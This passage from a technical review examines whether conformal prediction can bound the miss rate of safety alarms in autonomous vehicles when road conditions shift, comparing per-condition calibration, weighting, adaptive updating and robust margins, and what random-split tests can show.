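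The diagnostic is much weaker for other kinds of model. The correlation across the supply-chain tasks was 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a small neural network, and neither was statistically significant. On two tasks, the neural network's largest input had a share of only about 28%, yet coverage fell by 61 and 78 points. Lee suggests that such a network can be sensitive to many inputs shifting together, which the share of a single input does not capture. This matters for road safety because systems that predict traffic or detect pedestrians usually run on neural networks. Lee's main analysis also excludes tasks with fewer than four classes, which rules out two-class tasks such as alarms.

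### New hospitals and a new mix of diagnoses

Medical images allow a more controlled comparison. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage met its target on new images from those clinics but not on images from two others. Coverage also fell short when they resampled the images from the original clinics to change the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue.

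Their second dataset, with seven kinds of skin lesion, shows why a changed mix is enough to break the bound. Overall coverage met the target, but only because coverage for ordinary moles, the most common kind, was above it. Coverage for each of the other six kinds, including melanoma, was below the target. If those kinds became more common, overall coverage would fall.

A threshold set from dangerous events alone keeps its guarantee if danger becomes more or less common, but not if the city or camera changes, which is the equivalent of moving to a new clinic. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics. This supports Luo and colleagues' advice to recalibrate when conditions change. However, someone has to notice the change and label the new data, and Mehrtens and colleagues warn that doing this for every site could be a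 heavy burden.

### The assumption and the theorem

Defenders of conformal prediction reply that these results show the assumption of exchangeability failed, not that the theorem is wrong. Eniolade (2026) makes this argument about an extreme case in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Five models for detecting kidney disease, developed on patients from a hospital in India, had coverage between 80% and 98% there, against a target of 90%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage was between 21% and 25%. Only 23.7% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled those in with typical values from the Indian data. Eniolade calls the result "not a failure of the conformal method itself", because the two groups were not exchangeable.

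Even so, the low coverage may reflect false alarms rather than missed disease. One model's coverage in Boston was 23.7%, exactly the share of patients who had the disease. Its other scores suggest that it gave nearly everyone a very high probability of disease. If so, it missed almost no sick patients, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

None of these studies set an alarm threshold from dangerous events and then counted the misses after a shift. They show that exchangeability can fail badly and that coverage can then fall by 70 percentage points or more. They don't show how often this happens on the road or how it affects the miss rate there.

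Still, anyone who counts every failure in the field only against the assumption concedes most of what the critics want. The theorem alone guarantees that a particular car will miss at most 5% of dangerous events next winter, on average, only if those events are exchangeable with the recorded ones. The calibration data cannot establish that condition, because they contain nothing from next winter. A manufacturer that promises a 5% miss rate in use therefore needs separate evidence that the condition holds, or that the miss rate stays low when it doesn't.

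## The case for repairing the bound by condition or over time

Researchers who hold the third view accept that conditions change and that an old threshold can then miss too many dangerous events. They think a designer can still limit the miss rate by using information about the change, either known in advance or gathered while the system runs. The four main repairs each need different information.

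| Repair | How it works | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Calibrate separately for fog, night and other conditions | The current condition, and enough dangerous events from it |
| Weighting | Give more weight to calibration events that resemble the next one | Which events resemble it |
| Online updating | Lower the threshold after each miss and raise it after each catch | Which dangerous events the system missed |
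| Robust threshold | Lower the threshold by a safety margin | The largest shift to expect |

### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

The most direct evidence on road images is the November 2026 study *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, by Taylor, Picón and Dhakal. They used YOLOv8x, a published neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a confidence score. They changed only the confidence threshold below which the system discards a box. The loss for an image was the fraction of its labelled objects that no remaining box matched. They used conformal risk control to set the threshold, with a target miss rate of 20%.

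Their first tests used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. They divided the images at random into calibration and test halves 200 times. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and it broke the 20% target there in 98% of the splits. Separate thresholds missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, at a cost of 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. (A false alarm here is a box that matches no labelled object. It need not lead to a warning for the driver.)

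The failure in fog is compatible with a bound that holds overall. The team lists 889 usable DAWN images, of which 256, or 29%, show fog. If the single threshold missed just under 20% of objects over the whole set, it must have missed about 18% in the other three kinds of weather, which offset the higher miss rate in fog. The separate thresholds gave miss rates slightly below 20% mainly because their calibration sets were small. With about 93 calibration images, roughly half of those that show rain, the conformal formula allows an average calibration loss of only 19.1%.

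The second dataset, BDD100K, is a large collection of driving images that includes many night scenes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal used it to count misses on the road after a shift, which none of the critics' studies did. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. The bound clearly failed, but the miss rate less than doubled. In Lee's worst supply-chain tasks, by comparison, error rates rose to nearly ten times the target. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the miss rate back within 20%, but they let through 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

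So separate calibration restored the bound in every condition where they tried it, but 20% is a lenient target. For 11% to 18% of the objects, the detector proposed no matching box even at its lowest confidence setting, so no threshold could reach a target of 5% or 10%. The calibration and test halves also came from the same collection of images. The bound assumes exchangeability within each kind of weather, and thin morning mist may not be exchangeable with dense fog on a motorway.

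To pick the right threshold, the system must also know the weather while the car is driving, when it has no weather labels like those in DAWN. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed.

A designer can partly avoid this problem by grouping the calibration images by estimated weather instead of true weather. If the same estimator labels the calibration images and the new ones, and all the images are exchangeable, then the images labelled as fog are also exchangeable with each other, so the bound holds for them. No separate bound covers images of real fog that the estimator mislabels as rain.

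The results so far come from the study's baseline. The proposed replacement is a dial that lets the user set how many false alarms to accept for each avoided miss, and it needs no weather label. The dial has no bound on misses yet. The step that would give it a bound for each condition is only planned, as is most of the dial's evaluation.

### Averages and groups

An overall bound can hide a high error rate in one condition, as with the smoke-only images in Sandireddy's fire-alarm study. The rarer the condition, the higher its error rate can be.

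In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated car with faulty steering and drive. The car is a model of a research vehicle that can steer, drive and brake each wheel independently. The researchers wanted to predict how far the car would stray sideways from its planned path, so that it could reject manoeuvres it could no longer carry out safely. They took the shapes of 222 road segments from measurements of the ring road in Braunschweig, Germany, and combined each with 15 manoeuvres and 10 levels of damage, for 33,300 simulated runs.

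A neural network predicted an interval for the largest sideways deviation, and conformal calibration on 4,000 runs adjusted the interval to reach 90% coverage. On 4,000 test runs, a single calibration gave 90.8% coverage overall. But coverage was 94.3% on the straighter roads and 84.8% on the more curved ones, so the error rate on the more curved roads was 15.2%, nearly three times the rate on the straighter ones. These figures are consistent with about 63% of the test runs being on straighter roads.

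Reuter and colleagues then calibrated the two groups separately, still using one network trained on all the data. Coverage was 90.5% on the straighter roads and 90.8% on the curved ones. This shows how separate calibration works, but only in a simulation where the road shapes were the only measured data. The researchers say they cannot vouch for the predictor on a real vehicle without real tests. The 90% also applies to all runs, not to dangerous deviations alone.

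Separate calibration also helps when the mix of conditions changes, which bears on the critics' case. If the miss rate is at most 5% in fog, in rain and at night, it is at most 5% for any mixture of the three, so the bound still holds in a winter with twice as much fog. A shift that only changes how common the conditions are, like the changed mix of tissue samples in Mehrtens and colleagues' experiment, does not break the bound if the designer has chosen the right groups. A change within a group, such as a new camera or a new kind of fog, still can.

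Choosing the groups is difficult, and Reuter and colleagues found no guidance on it in the original work on the method. They compared several statistical scores and chose road curvature after trying different predictors. But in one of their tests for uneven uncertainty, severe damage to at least two steering or drive functions scored far higher than curvature. Coverage for badly damaged cars could therefore be well below 90% even after the repair, and they do not report it separately.

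More groups also require more data. At a 5% target, each group needs at least 19 dangerous events, and Luo and colleagues advise about 30. Dividing the data by four kinds of weather, day or night, and three types of road makes 24 groups, which need at least 456 dangerous events and preferably about 720. The conformal method was attractive because it needed only a few dozen events, and it loses that advantage with this many groups.

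### Weighting the calibration events

Conditions often change gradually, with no natural boundary between groups. A designer can then keep all the calibration events but give those that seem most relevant more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out what this can guarantee. For an alarm, give each of the n dangerous calibration events a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and give the new event a weight of 1. The threshold is then the highest calibration score for which

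1 + (total weight of the events that score lower) ≤ α · (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary threshold rule.

The theorem uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of events and its distribution after the new event and the i-th calibration event have traded places. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage falls below its target by at most

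(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

When only dangerous events enter the calculation, the miss rate can also exceed the miss target by at most this amount. If there was no shift and the events are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds whatever the weights, though weighting uses the data less efficiently.

Suppose a team has 100 dangerous events from summer and 50 from winter, all independent, and the next event will occur in winter. Let the distance between a summer event and a winter event be 0.3. Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most 2 × 0.3 − 0.3², or 0.51, for each summer event and zero for each winter event. With equal weights, the miss rate could exceed its target by up to 34 percentage points. If the team gives each summer event a weight of 0.1, this limit drops to 8.4 points. If it gives summer events no weight, the full bound holds, but the threshold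 depends on only the 50 winter events.

For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. In an alarm system with a 5% target, the weights, including that of the new event, must add up to at least 20. Their sum is always less than 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ must be above 0.95, or the alarm sounds constantly.

The team in the example knew that the distance was 0.3, but a real team would not, because the distance depends on events that have not happened yet. Even when new events arrive, estimating the distance reliably takes many of them, and a team with that many labelled events could calibrate on them instead. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum is small. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal conclude that the weights are heuristics in practice, and chose separate thresholds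 instead.

Sensible guesses can still help. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal also cite a weighted form of conformal risk control, by Farinhas and colleagues, which lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% in simulated series with abrupt changes, where the target was 20%.

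An older form of weighting, by Tibshirani and colleagues, corrects the shift exactly but needs stronger assumptions. It weights each calibration case by how much more common such inputs are in the new setting than in the old. The relation between input and outcome must stay the same, and the designer must know the ratio of frequencies or be able to estimate it very accurately. Ice on the road violates the first assumption, because the same positions and speeds lead to more collisions than on dry asphalt.

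Unlabelled recordings from the new setting are much easier to get than labelled ones. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) label the new data with a classifier and calibrate on those labels. Their bound on the lost coverage grows with the classifier's loss on the old data and with the size of the shift. In tests on distorted versions of standard image sets, with a target of 80%, the basic method sometimes lowered coverage. On a mildly distorted set with 100 classes, coverage fell from 75% with the old calibration to 42% with the classifier's labels. A refined version, which assigns random labels where the classifier is uncertain, reached 93%, but its prediction sets averaged 15 labels, compared with about 6 for calibration on true labels.

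The plain version would be particularly risky for an alarm. If the system labels its own recordings, it labels the dangerous events it missed as safe. Those events are then left out of the calibration set, which contains only dangerous events with high scores, so the threshold ends up too high.

### Updating the threshold after each outcome

The designer can also leave the shift unmeasured and correct the threshold whenever errors become too frequent. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this:

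α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the fixed target, and α(t) is the working target the system uses to compute its threshold for case t. The error err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a catch, and the step size γ determines how strongly the system reacts. For a miss bound, t counts only dangerous events.

The table shows four steps with a 5% target, a step size of 0.005 and a fixed set of 59 calibration events.

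| Dangerous event | Working target | Threshold | Outcome | New working target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | Third-lowest score | Caught | 5.025% |
| 2 | 5.025% | Third-lowest score | Caught | 5.050% |
| 3 | 5.050% | Third-lowest score | Missed | 4.575% |
| 4 | 4.575% | Second-lowest score | Caught | 4.600% |

One miss lowers the working target by as much as 19 catches raise it, so the target stays level only if the system misses one event in 20. After the miss, the system must catch 17 events in a row before the threshold returns to the third-lowest score.

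Gibbs and Candès prove a long-run bound that needs no assumption about the data. If the working target falls below zero, the system warns about everything, so it can't miss and the target rises again. The working target therefore never falls below −γ, and by the same reasoning it never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T events gives

number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

The last term is bounded because the working target is bounded. The miss rate over T events therefore differs from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ), which is 191/T with the numbers above. Most of that allowance is for too few misses. The same equation limits excess misses, which matter for safety, to (α(1) + γ)/γ, or 11 beyond the expected 5%, however long the system runs and however much conditions change.

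Gibbs and Candès tested the rule by predicting the daily volatility of stock prices with 90% intervals. A fixed calibration failed badly for some stocks, such as the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept coverage over two-year windows about as close to 90% as it would have been if the errors were independent. They displayed four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule worked well on all 12.

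Like the ordinary bound, the long-run bound allows misses to cluster, for instance on a few foggy mornings. In *AdaptNC*, Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) extend online updating for robots and write that they do not expect to meet their coverage target at all times. They aim for the right long-run rate, assuming that conditions settle after a period of change.

A small step size makes the rule behave almost like a fixed threshold, while a large one makes the threshold swing between too cautious and too lax. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it gave fairly stable results and still adapted. In theory, the best value depends on how fast conditions change. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes the need to know this in advance by running several step sizes side by side and giving more weight to those that have recently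 done well.

Even in stable conditions, a constant step keeps the threshold moving. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of the resulting loss in performance is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated alarm with independent misses would miss 500 of 10,000 events on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. It would miss more than 511 about 30% of the time, so a rule that never exceeds 511 must sometimes depart from the correct threshold. They also prove that the loss disappears, apart from constant factors, if the error rate over T events may deviate from its target by an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the error count is about to leave the permitted range.

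### When nobody records the miss

The adaptive rule suits stock prices because the outcome is known every day. An alarm system needs a way to detect its own misses, but as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal write, "a miss leaves no trace at run time." If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian and nobody is hurt, the recording looks uneventful. When a driver brakes in time after a warning, the data may not show whether the danger was real, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

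Unrecorded misses push the threshold in the wrong direction. If the system records only the events it caught, every update raises the working target and makes the alarm less sensitive. With the step size above, the target doubles from 5% to 10% after 200 catches, while the record shows no misses.

Partial records do damage too. Suppose that the system records every catch but only a share q of its misses. The updates balance when 5% of the recorded events are misses, and the true miss rate is then

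α / (α + q(1 − α)).

The true miss rate settles at 9.5% if half the misses go unrecorded, and at about 34% if nine in ten do. The proof is still correct in both cases, but it bounds only the rate of recorded misses.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most research on online updating assumes complete feedback. It studies a setting in which the true label appears only when the prediction set contains it, so a missing label always means the system made an error. This differs from an alarm that is updated only on the dangers it catches, because its silence could mean either that it missed a danger or that there was none.

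Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume even less in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. Their system receives no feedback on whether its predictions were right. It sets aside random cases, makes no prediction for them and obtains their correct labels. Over T cases, it does this for a share of T^(−1/3) on average, which is 10,000 labels for a million cases. Its expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as this share.

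A car company could likewise have people label randomly chosen recordings. But if one recording in 10,000 contains a dangerous event, labelling 10,000 of them will find only about one. The guarantee also applies to all cases together, not to the dangerous ones alone. The company therefore still needs another way to find dangerous events, including those that didn't trigger an alarm.

Feedback may also come too late. According to *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the usual guarantees "hinge on timely feedback". El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when each outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction. They show that the rule then splits into τ separate, interleaved sequences. With a delay of five steps, the outcome of case 1 affects case 6, then case 11, and so on. Each sequence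 can accumulate its own excess errors, so the limit of 11 extra misses becomes 11τ.

They propose comparing the delay with how long conditions last. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance very well for one kind of time series and less well for two others. For a car, the ratio is often unfavorable. For example, if fog lasts a morning and staff need a week to review the recordings, the results come after the fog has cleared.

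The adaptive rule is more useful for a fleet than for a single car. If the fleet's vehicles share a threshold and together meet 1,000 dangerous events a year, the rule limits misses in the first year to 61, or 6.1%, provided that the fleet identifies every event promptly. The threshold would hardly ever change for one driver who meets a dangerous event every few years.

### A margin for a limited shift

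A designer who cannot rely on feedback can lower the threshold in advance. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which keeps its guarantee for every new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one.

The calculation is simplest for total variation distance. If the distributions of old and new danger scores are at most r apart, the probability that a dangerous event scores below a given threshold can rise by at most r. The designer therefore calibrates with a miss target of α − r instead of α. With a 5% target and r = 3%, the designer calibrates at 2%, which takes at least 49 dangerous events instead of 19. If r is 5% or more, only an alarm that always sounds is certain to meet the target.

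Another version assumes the shift changes each score by at most a fixed amount. If fog can lower a danger score by no more than 0.1, the designer lowers the threshold by 0.1. The designer can also combine the two margins.

On night images in BDD100K, the miss rate was as high as 36% against a target of 20%, so r was at least about 16 percentage points in the worst condition. To allow a margin that large, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal would have had to calibrate on clear days with a target of about 4%. Their detector could hardly have met that target, because there are many objects it never finds.

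Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the margin small by first adjusting for what they can observe. They simulated a car passing two other vehicles in a two-lane corridor, in ten environments where the other vehicles' behaviour differed increasingly from the calibration data. The car briefly measured how fast the others were moving sideways. A generative model, trained on five of the environments, then produced artificial prediction errors typical of that behaviour, and the car calibrated on these. The margin only had to cover the remaining difference between the artificial and real errors.

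The target was 90% coverage of the other vehicles' paths. When the car planned its whole route at the start, the version with the old calibration data and the version with artificial data but no margin both often violated the safety distance. The two versions with a margin met the coverage target in all ten environments and were almost always safe. When the car replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even in the versions with poor coverage, so part of the safety came from the feedback rather than the conformal bound.

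This supports combining an observed condition with a margin for what the observation leaves out, though the evidence comes only from a small simulation with shifts the researchers designed. The method also required an estimate of r, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without some prior knowledge. They estimated it from a few runs in the new environment. For an environment without such runs, they propose borrowing data from the most similar ones.

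On the road, the most similar recorded conditions may not be similar enough, and then the margin is a guess. A designer can better justify a choice of r when physics limits the shift. Siahkali and colleagues consider a bounded shift a natural assumption for sensors whose disturbances have physical limits. That assumption could apply to a dirty lens or a known loss of radar range, but it is harder to defend for the behaviour of other drivers.

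## What a test on random splits can and cannot show

In the tests that favour the miss bound, Luo and colleagues, Sandireddy, and Feldman and colleagues all shuffled their data and split them at random into calibration and test sets. The miss rates came out as promised. But the dispute is about whether the data are exchangeable, and shuffling makes them exchangeable even if the original recordings were not. These tests therefore cannot show whether the assumption holds for the original recordings.

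### Why shuffled data pass

A fair shuffle makes every order of the events equally likely, which is all that exchangeability requires, wherever the events came from. Suppose a pool holds 50 dangerous events from summer and 50 from winter, and every winter event scores lower than every summer one. With a 5% target and 50 calibration events, the threshold is the second-lowest calibration score. If a team calibrates on the summer events and tests on the winter ones, its system misses every winter event. If the team instead shuffles the pool and divides it in half, the system misses only 3.9% of the test events on average (2/51), because each half contains about 25 winter events and the threshold falls among the winter scores.

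The same reasoning explains the whole spread of results. If we line up all the events in the pool from lowest score to highest, the system misses a test event when it falls below the k-th calibration event. The shuffle only determines which places in the line belong to calibration events, and every choice of places is equally likely. The spread in the number of misses therefore depends on k and the sizes of the two sets, but not on the roads, the weather or the model. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) proves this for any exchangeable data without tied scores.

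Repeating the split doesn't add evidence about the assumption. Averaging over a hundred splits gives a much more precise estimate than one split does, but it estimates k/(n + 1), which the team knew before recording any data.

Random splits can hide coverage failures that appear when the data are split by time. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) applies conformal prediction to E-OBS, a set of European weather records, with a 90% coverage target for each agent in a cost-sharing scheme. With random splits, average coverage was about 96% in every setting, and at most 5.1% of the agents were below 90%. With splits in time order, average coverage was still between 93% and 96%, but up to 25.2% of the agents were below 90%. The lowest coverage for any agent was 49.1%, compared with 85.6% under random splits. Because the data and the method were the same, the paper attributes the difference to real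 change over time.

### What the test does measure

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using random splits to check the code. They give formulas for how much the measured coverage should vary by chance, and a larger deviation suggests a fault in the implementation. Suppose a programming error makes a system use the fourth-lowest of 59 scores instead of the third-lowest. Its average miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.7%. With 100 test events in each split, the average over 100 splits has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points, so the error would be easy to see.

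The test can also detect leakage, in which events used to train the model are reused for calibration. If the model was trained on the calibration events but not on the test events, it usually gives the calibration events higher danger scores. The threshold is then too high, and the miss rate on the test events exceeds the bound. The test cannot detect leakage if the model was trained on the whole pool, because its scores are then too good on both the calibration and test events. The miss rate meets the bound, and the false alarm rate looks better than it will be in use.

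Methods without a proven guarantee can fail badly on shuffled data. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) add margins to the boxes that an object detector draws, so that the margins contain the edges of the true box about 90% of the time. Over 100 random splits of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, their simplest conformal method reached 88% or 89% with each of four detectors, while two popular methods without a guarantee reached 21% and 8%. This is a good reason to prefer the conformal method, at least where its assumption holds.

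Interval width shows which of the four detectors is best, because no theorem fixes it. The average interval was 42 pixels wide for the best detector and 62 for the worst. Coverage was nearly identical for all four, so it is almost no help in ranking them.

For an alarm, the corresponding quantity is the false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues tested an alarm for failed grasps by a robotic gripper. With a target miss rate of 5%, their system missed 5% of the failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the danger score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to at least 90%. No one could have told the working predictor from the random numbers by the miss rates alone.

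The low false alarm rate on nuScenes describes the pooled recordings, so it may not hold in a new city. Random splits can still show that some kinds of event in the pool are missed more often than others, as smoke-only images were in Sandireddy's study.

### How far one threshold can stray

A car on the road uses one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set can leave its miss rate permanently above the target. The ranks of the scores determine the probability of this.

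Suppose the n calibration events and all future dangerous events are independent draws from one distribution, with no tied scores. For each calibration event, consider the share of all dangerous events that score lower. These n shares are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The system misses dangerous events that score below its threshold, which is the k-th lowest calibration score, so its true miss rate is the k-th lowest of the n shares.

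The true miss rate exceeds a value r exactly when fewer than k of the calibration events come from the lowest-scoring share r of all dangerous events. Each calibration event has probability r of coming from there, so

P(true miss rate > r) = Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j events out of n. Statisticians call this the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the figure that the ordinary bound limits.

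With 59 events and a 5% target, k is 3 and the mean true miss rate is exactly 5%. The probabilities that none, one or two of the calibration events come from the lowest-scoring 5% are 4.8%, 15.1% and 23.0%. The total is about 43%, so about 43 teams in 100 would get a threshold that misses more than 5% of dangerous events for as long as they use it. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 6% for the probability of a true miss rate above 10%. The middle 90% of teams would have true miss rates between 1.4% and 10.3%.

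Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider the ordinary guarantee of little use when calibration sets are small. They have aircraft design in mind, where data for any one region can be scarce. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, they find that about 46% of predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have true coverage below 86%.

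More calibration data narrow the spread, but slowly. Marques calculates how many calibration cases are needed to bring long-run coverage within a given distance of the target. If the target miss rate is 5%, a calibration set with 29 dangerous events gives a 95% probability that the true miss rate is within five percentage points of the target. Getting within one point with the same probability takes 1,806 events.

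A finite test set adds its own sampling error. If a split has m dangerous test events, the measured miss rate follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and its variance is

k(n + 1 − k)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 59 calibration events, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The miss rate measured on 100 test events has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A measured rate of 2% or 9% on a single split would therefore be unremarkable.

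### The variance between the Lyft splits

Across 100 random splits of the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate was very low, for example 0.0014 at a target of 6%. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that failures rarely cluster, and that the test sets were not a mixture of some with no failures and others with catastrophic ones.

A variance of 0.0014 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which is more than half the average of about 6%. Since the calibration and test sets were the same size, each probably held about 50 unsafe events. The last column of the table was calculated for this report, not by Luo and colleagues. It applies the formula above to 50 calibration and 50 test events, with the average miss rate equal to the target.

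| Miss target | Reported variance | Reported standard deviation | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 points | 5.9 points |

The reported spread is about what chance alone would produce. The remaining differences probably come from the small number of trials and from event counts that varied between splits. For instance, with 70 unsafe events on each side of the split, the expected spread at 6% would be 4.0 points.

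Chance also produces some of the extremes that Luo and colleagues thought they had ruled out. With 50 events in each half of the split and the third-lowest score as the threshold, about 12% of splits would have no misses, and about 8% would have at least seven, a miss rate of 14% or more.

The more serious problem is that clustering could not have raised this variance, because the spread between random splits depends only on the scores and not on which events happened together. If all the lowest-scoring events in the Lyft data came from one foggy morning, the system would miss them one after another on the road. Shuffling scatters them over both sets, so the spread is the same as if they had come from different days. Luo and colleagues had also drawn only one trajectory from each scene, which removed any correlation within a scene before they measured the variance.

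The paper says users need not worry much about correlated failures "as long as the test samples are not inherently highly correlated". With that condition the claim is correct, but it follows from the mathematics, so the Lyft results add no support. A fleet owner wants to know whether the condition holds. Testing that would mean keeping the data from each day and drive together, fixing a threshold, and checking whether the misses are concentrated in a few days or drives.

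### A promise about one particular threshold

A manufacturer may not want to accept a 43% chance that its own threshold misses too many dangerous events. It can make the stronger promise that, with 95% confidence, this particular threshold misses at most 5% of them. The 95% refers to the random draw of calibration data, so at most one team in 20 that follows the procedure gets a threshold that misses more than 5%.

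To keep this promise, the team uses the Beta distribution to find the highest k for which the probability of a true miss rate above 5% is at most 5%. With 59 events, that probability is 43% for the third-lowest score, 20% for the second-lowest and 4.8% for the lowest. The team must therefore set the threshold at the lowest score, so that every calibration event would have raised an alarm. The average miss rate falls to 1/60, or 1.7%, but the lower threshold causes more false alarms. With 58 events, the team could not make the promise at all, because the probability would be 5.1% even for the lowest score.

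This procedure is the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user sets a limit on one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. Tong and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), after finding in simulations that choosing a threshold that keeps the sample error within the limit does not reliably keep the true error within it. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the probability of breaking the limit depends only on k, the limit and the number of held-out cases, so the algorithm works with any model that produces a score. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses it, with default settings of a 10% error limit and 90% confidence.

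The conformal rule controls the mean of the Beta distribution, and the closely related umbrella algorithm controls its upper tail. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) interprets the conformal method as a version of the much older tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks, and derives the same distribution from them.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues want users of conformal prediction to limit how often the error rate exceeds its target, as well as controlling its average. For an alarm with 100 dangerous calibration events and a 10% target, that would mean using the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. The relative difference shrinks with more data. With 1,000 events and a 5% target, the stronger guarantee requires the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th.

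Luo and colleagues present guarantees of this kind as impractical for rare events. Their figure of about 600 events at a 5% target comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of events required grows as 1/ε² for a target miss rate ε, compared with 1/ε for the conformal bound. The inequality is the tightest possible up to constants, as they say, when misses are about as common as catches, because a measured rate fluctuates most then. When misses are rare, the exact calculation gives a much smaller number. A system that misses 5% of dangerous events catches 59 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so a clean record on 59 independent events is enough to certify at 95% confidence that a fixed system misses less than 5%. For a target of ε, a clean record on roughly 3/ε events is enough, which is of the same order as the conformal requirement.

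| Miss target | Minimum for the average bound | Minimum for 95% confidence, exact | Minimum for 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The stronger promise requires about three times as many dangerous events as the average bound. At a 5% target it requires 59, so Luo and colleagues are right that 30 are too few. A fixed system needs 93 if it missed one event and 124 if it missed two. But a team that can collect 50 dangerous events should be able to collect 59.

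They also count it as an advantage that the conformal guarantee always holds, while the other holds only with a stated probability. The difference is more in wording than in risk, because the conformal guarantee is an average that already includes the unlucky calibration sets. A 5% average over all teams doesn't help a team that draws one of those sets. Neither guarantee covers a change in road conditions. In the example with summer and winter events, a team that calibrated on summer events with 95% confidence would still miss every winter event.

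The conformal bound still has one advantage, because it allows the new events to depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a guarantee about a particular threshold needs independent events, because otherwise the calibration scores may not converge to their true distribution as their number grows. Marques derives the Beta distribution from exchangeability alone, but the derivation requires the calibration events and the entire stream of future events to be exchangeable together. Fifty-nine frames from a handful of drives would not meet either condition.

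## Correlated frames and the number of independent events

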